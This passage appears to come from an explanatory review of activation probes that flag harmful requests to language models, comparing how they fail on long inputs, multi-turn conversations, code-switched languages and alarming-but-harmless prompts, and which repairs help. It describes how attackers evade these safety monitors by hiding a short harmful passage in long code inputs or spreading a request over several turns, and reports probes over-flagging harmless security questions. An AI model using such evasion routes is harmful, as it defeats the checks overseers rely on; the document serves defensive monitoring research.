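The few-shot gate also has a separate threshold for each language, which makes it hard to choose one when a message mixes languages. For a language with no labelled examples, a developer could leave activations unchanged whenever the classifier detects no harm, as CAST does. If the classifier missed a harmful request, the model would then reply as it does without steering, and the gate would no longer suppress refusals the model would otherwise give.

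## Tests of probes: new languages, domains and input lengths

A probe can also flag requests without changing the model's activations. Google uses probes this way in Gemini, drawing on Kramár and colleagues' study of cyberattack requests. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, but also tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens.

### A short harmful passage in a long input

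A probe can score every token, but it then has to combine these scores into one for the whole input. The simplest way is to average them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Suppose a probe averages its token scores and flags a prompt when the average is above 0. A harmful passage has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 50)/100 = 1.5, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same passage appears in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (200 − 9,950)/10,000 = −0.975, and the probe misses it.

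Taking the highest token score instead gives 4 in both cases, but a long harmless input is then more likely to set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for an input of 100 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average of token scores over every run of ten adjacent tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, a stray token that scores 4 among nine that score −1 gives an average of only −0.5, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 give an average of 4.

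### Errors for each type of traffic

To make long inputs, the team combined short requests with code from public repositories, placing the harmful requests before, after or within the code. Only the third probe in this table had long inputs in its training data, and no long inputs were among the prompts used to set the thresholds:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
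|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

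Averaging fails on long inputs, much as expected from the example. Learned weights helped only a little, because hundreds of thousands of other tokens still diluted the harmful ones. The paper says in one place that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in its results they raised none and missed most of the attacks. Taking the highest score caught nearly all the long attacks but increased false alarms. Two other versions of that method flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long inputs.

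Either a better architecture or training on long inputs was enough to make a probe work on long inputs. The selected probe, which had not trained on long inputs, did almost as well on them as the attention probe that had. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

Conversations were harder for the probes. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to work across all types of traffic. A probe that searches for the most suspicious ten tokens can find a harmful passage anywhere, but an attacker can spread a request over several turns so that no single passage looks harmful. The probe then has to learn from examples what such conversations look like. All the probes were trained on some of these examples, but the selected one still missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The main comparison includes no probe trained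 without such conversations, so it doesn't show how much that training data helped.

The selected probe's overall error is only 2.64% because the overall score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. False alarms on harmless security questions count even less than misses. The probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, such as requests to review code for vulnerabilities, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Security students and professionals would therefore face about ten times as many false alarms as other programmers. The team deliberately accepted this higher rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same security questions.

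The threshold did carry over to one new domain. The ordinary harmless prompts used to set it were unrelated to coding, but it still raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of those in the test, which were all about coding.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks the same inputs, so a developer can run the probe first and use the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. The system accepts a request that scores below a lower threshold, flags one that scores above an upper threshold, and passes anything in between to the language model.

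When Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of their probe's cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower overall error than either alone. Passing on too many cases raised the error again. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to defer 35% of cases to keep 99% of the AUROC of a panel of judge models. Even that may be optimistic, because they chose the 35% after seeing the results and the test prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the correct labels.

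### Adding ten languages to the training data

The same paper, from November 2026, tests the most obvious repair for language. For each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, Li and colleagues trained one probe on English and another on ten languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba. They compared the two on the same activations, using 100 prompts per language. Outside English, the prompts were code-switched, meaning that they mixed English with the other language. These are the AUROCs:

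| Model | English prompts, English probe | All prompts, English probe | All prompts, ten-language probe | Languages improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.483 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.576 | 0.546 | 0.518 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.474 | 0.461 | 0.494 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.496 | 0.516 | 0.491 | 4 of 10 |

Retraining improved results for 19 of the 40 combinations of model and language and worsened them for 21. After retraining, the AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.557. A repeat on Llama 3.1 70B gave an AUROC of 0.489 before retraining and 0.494 after.

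These results are weak evidence against diverse training data, because the first column shows that the English probes barely worked on English prompts. Too few languages in the training data can't explain that failure, so adding more had little chance of fixing it.

Most of the changes could also be due to chance. With 100 prompts split evenly between harmful and harmless, random guessing would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, and 77 of the 80 scores for individual languages lie in that range. Gemma's retrained probe scored exactly 0.505 in five languages, which would be unlikely if it were responding to the prompts.

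Another weakness is that the labels came from Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, rather than from people. If a classifier randomly mislabels a share $e$ of the examples, and the two classes are equally common, a perfect probe would score an AUROC of $1-e$. Llama Guard would have to mislabel half the examples for a perfect probe to score at chance, so random errors alone are an unlikely explanation. The labels may instead reflect something different from what the probes had learned to detect. In another of the paper's tests, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.98 at recognizing harmful requests.

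A useful test of whether adding training languages helps has to start with a probe that works in English but fails in another language, as Balani and Panda's did in Amharic. The few-shot gate of Aziz and colleagues is also better evidence, because its classifier already worked in well-resourced languages before examples from the target language improved the results.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

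A change of domain or dataset can impair a probe even within English. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words. It then tested them on 655 harmful prompts and 1,319 harmless but alarming ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, along with 500 ordinary instructions.

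| Model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Alarming harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The last column uses each probe's default threshold, an estimated 50% probability that the prompt is unsafe. At that threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. A test with only ordinary instructions as its harmless prompts would not have shown the over-flagging.

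Tsatsos also set a second threshold to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts. It caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, so a threshold chosen on one dataset can fail badly on another. But the change of dataset may not explain the whole drop. The second threshold caught fewer prompts than the default one, so it must have been stricter, which would be odd unless Tsatsos set it on prompts the probe had already seen in training. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 training prompts almost perfectly and give the harmful ones such high scores that even a strict threshold catches 90% of them. If so, setting the threshold on separate XSTest prompts would avoid part of the drop.

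A new threshold can't repair the lower AUROC. If scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, the share of harmless prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful ones is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 1.28\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the OR-Bench prompts, this gives 45% for the best of the four probes and 75% for the worst.

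Part of the problem is that the probes respond to vocabulary. A classifier trained on the same XSTest data, but given only the text of the prompts, had an AUROC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, barely below the Llama probe's. Tsatsos also cites *False Sense of Security* (2026), which found that simple word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did, and that both did poorly on new data. A newer set of probes trained by Li and colleagues transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 on requests and labels from an outside source, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier.

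Changing the model hurt the probes' ranking of prompts less than changing the prompts did. Tsatsos moved each probe unchanged to two models that developers had trained further from the same starting model, and its AUROC on OR-Bench never fell by more than 0.015. But on the four successors trained to imitate a reasoning model, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the probes flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. A developer who checked only AUROC after such an update would miss the extra false alarms.

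Reusing a probe on an unrelated model is harder, because the numbers in that model's activations have different meanings. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations from a fixed set of example prompts. Probes trained on these angles kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC advantage over chance when moved to another model. The transfer sometimes failed even when the new model's activations contained the relevant information.

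### Do more labels repair the shift?

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much probes gain from extra labels. They built six large datasets and trained probes on 20 models with up to a million labels each. They define error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. With enough labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the model's size:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

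Here $N$ is the number of weights in billions, and $A$ and α are constants fitted for each task and family of models. With $D$ labels, the error is about

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is another fitted constant. The last fraction starts at 1 with no labels and shrinks toward 0. For telling true statements from false ones with Qwen2.5 7B, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000, 0.10 with 100,000 and still about 0.10 with a million. More labels of the same kind can't lower the error below the floor, but a larger model can. Each doubling of the Qwen2.5 model's size cut the floor by about 14% on this task.

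Wu and Wei drew their test prompts from the same six datasets as their training prompts, so their results don't show directly whether more labels correct for a shift in language or domain. Extra English labels improve a probe's fit to English but don't remove any difference between English and Yoruba. Labels from the new language or domain are more promising, and the study gives some idea of how many a developer would need.

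One of its datasets contains harmful requests and harmless twins that differ by a few words. Another puts requests like these inside emails, web pages and other material that an agent might read. The table gives the number of labels at which a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached each AUROC:

| AUROC | Requests on their own | Requests inside other material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 96 | 250 |
| 0.85 | 330 | 1,600 |
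| 0.90 | 920 | 8,200 |
| 0.95 | 19,000 | not reached with a million |

When the task format changed, the probe needed about nine times as many labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90, even though it had trained on the new format. If each language needed as many labels as requests on their own did, training a separate probe to that AUROC for each of a hundred languages would take 92,000 labels. The number could be much higher for languages the model understands poorly.

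The best architecture also depends on the number of labels. On the true-or-false task with Qwen2.5 32B, up to about 9,100 labels, a simple probe that reads one layer at the last token outperformed a larger one that reads every layer and token. With more labels, the larger probe did better. The simpler probe is therefore a sensible first choice for a developer with only a few hundred labelled prompts in a language.

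### Choosing a repair

A separate threshold is the easiest repair when the probe still ranks prompts correctly. It requires few harmful examples because the developer is fitting only one number. But showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

Referral to a larger model depends on the thresholds too. In the earlier illustration, harmful requests scored 3 on average in English and 1.5 in Yoruba, with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared threshold of 1.5. Suppose the system now passes everything within 0.5 of the threshold to a larger model that never makes a mistake. These are the shares of harmful requests that still get through:

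| System | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 6.7% | 50% |
| Shared threshold with referral | 2.3% | 31% |
| Separate thresholds | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Separate thresholds with referral | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Referral with a shared threshold helps Yoruba speakers, but nearly a third of harmful requests in Yoruba score so low that they are never passed to the larger model. Lowering the bottom of the shared range enough to cut that share to 2.3% would also pass on about two-thirds of harmless English requests. Setting the thresholds for each language first would require passing on far fewer requests. A real larger model also makes mistakes, and it may share the probe's weakness in Yoruba.

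Neither repair is enough when the probe ranks requests badly in a context. A new architecture is worth trying first if the activations contain a clear signal that the probe loses when it combines tokens, as with Gemini's long inputs. It won't help if harm in Amharic lies along a direction the probe never learned. The probe then has to be trained on labelled Amharic examples, including harmless requests that contain alarming words.

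Probes need the same checks on dialects. A probe could flag African American English too often, as older toxicity filters did, even if it scores harmful requests above harmless ones within each dialect. A developer could convert a set of harmless requests between African American English and mainstream American English, have speakers check the wording, and compare how often the probe flags each version at the threshold used in deployment.
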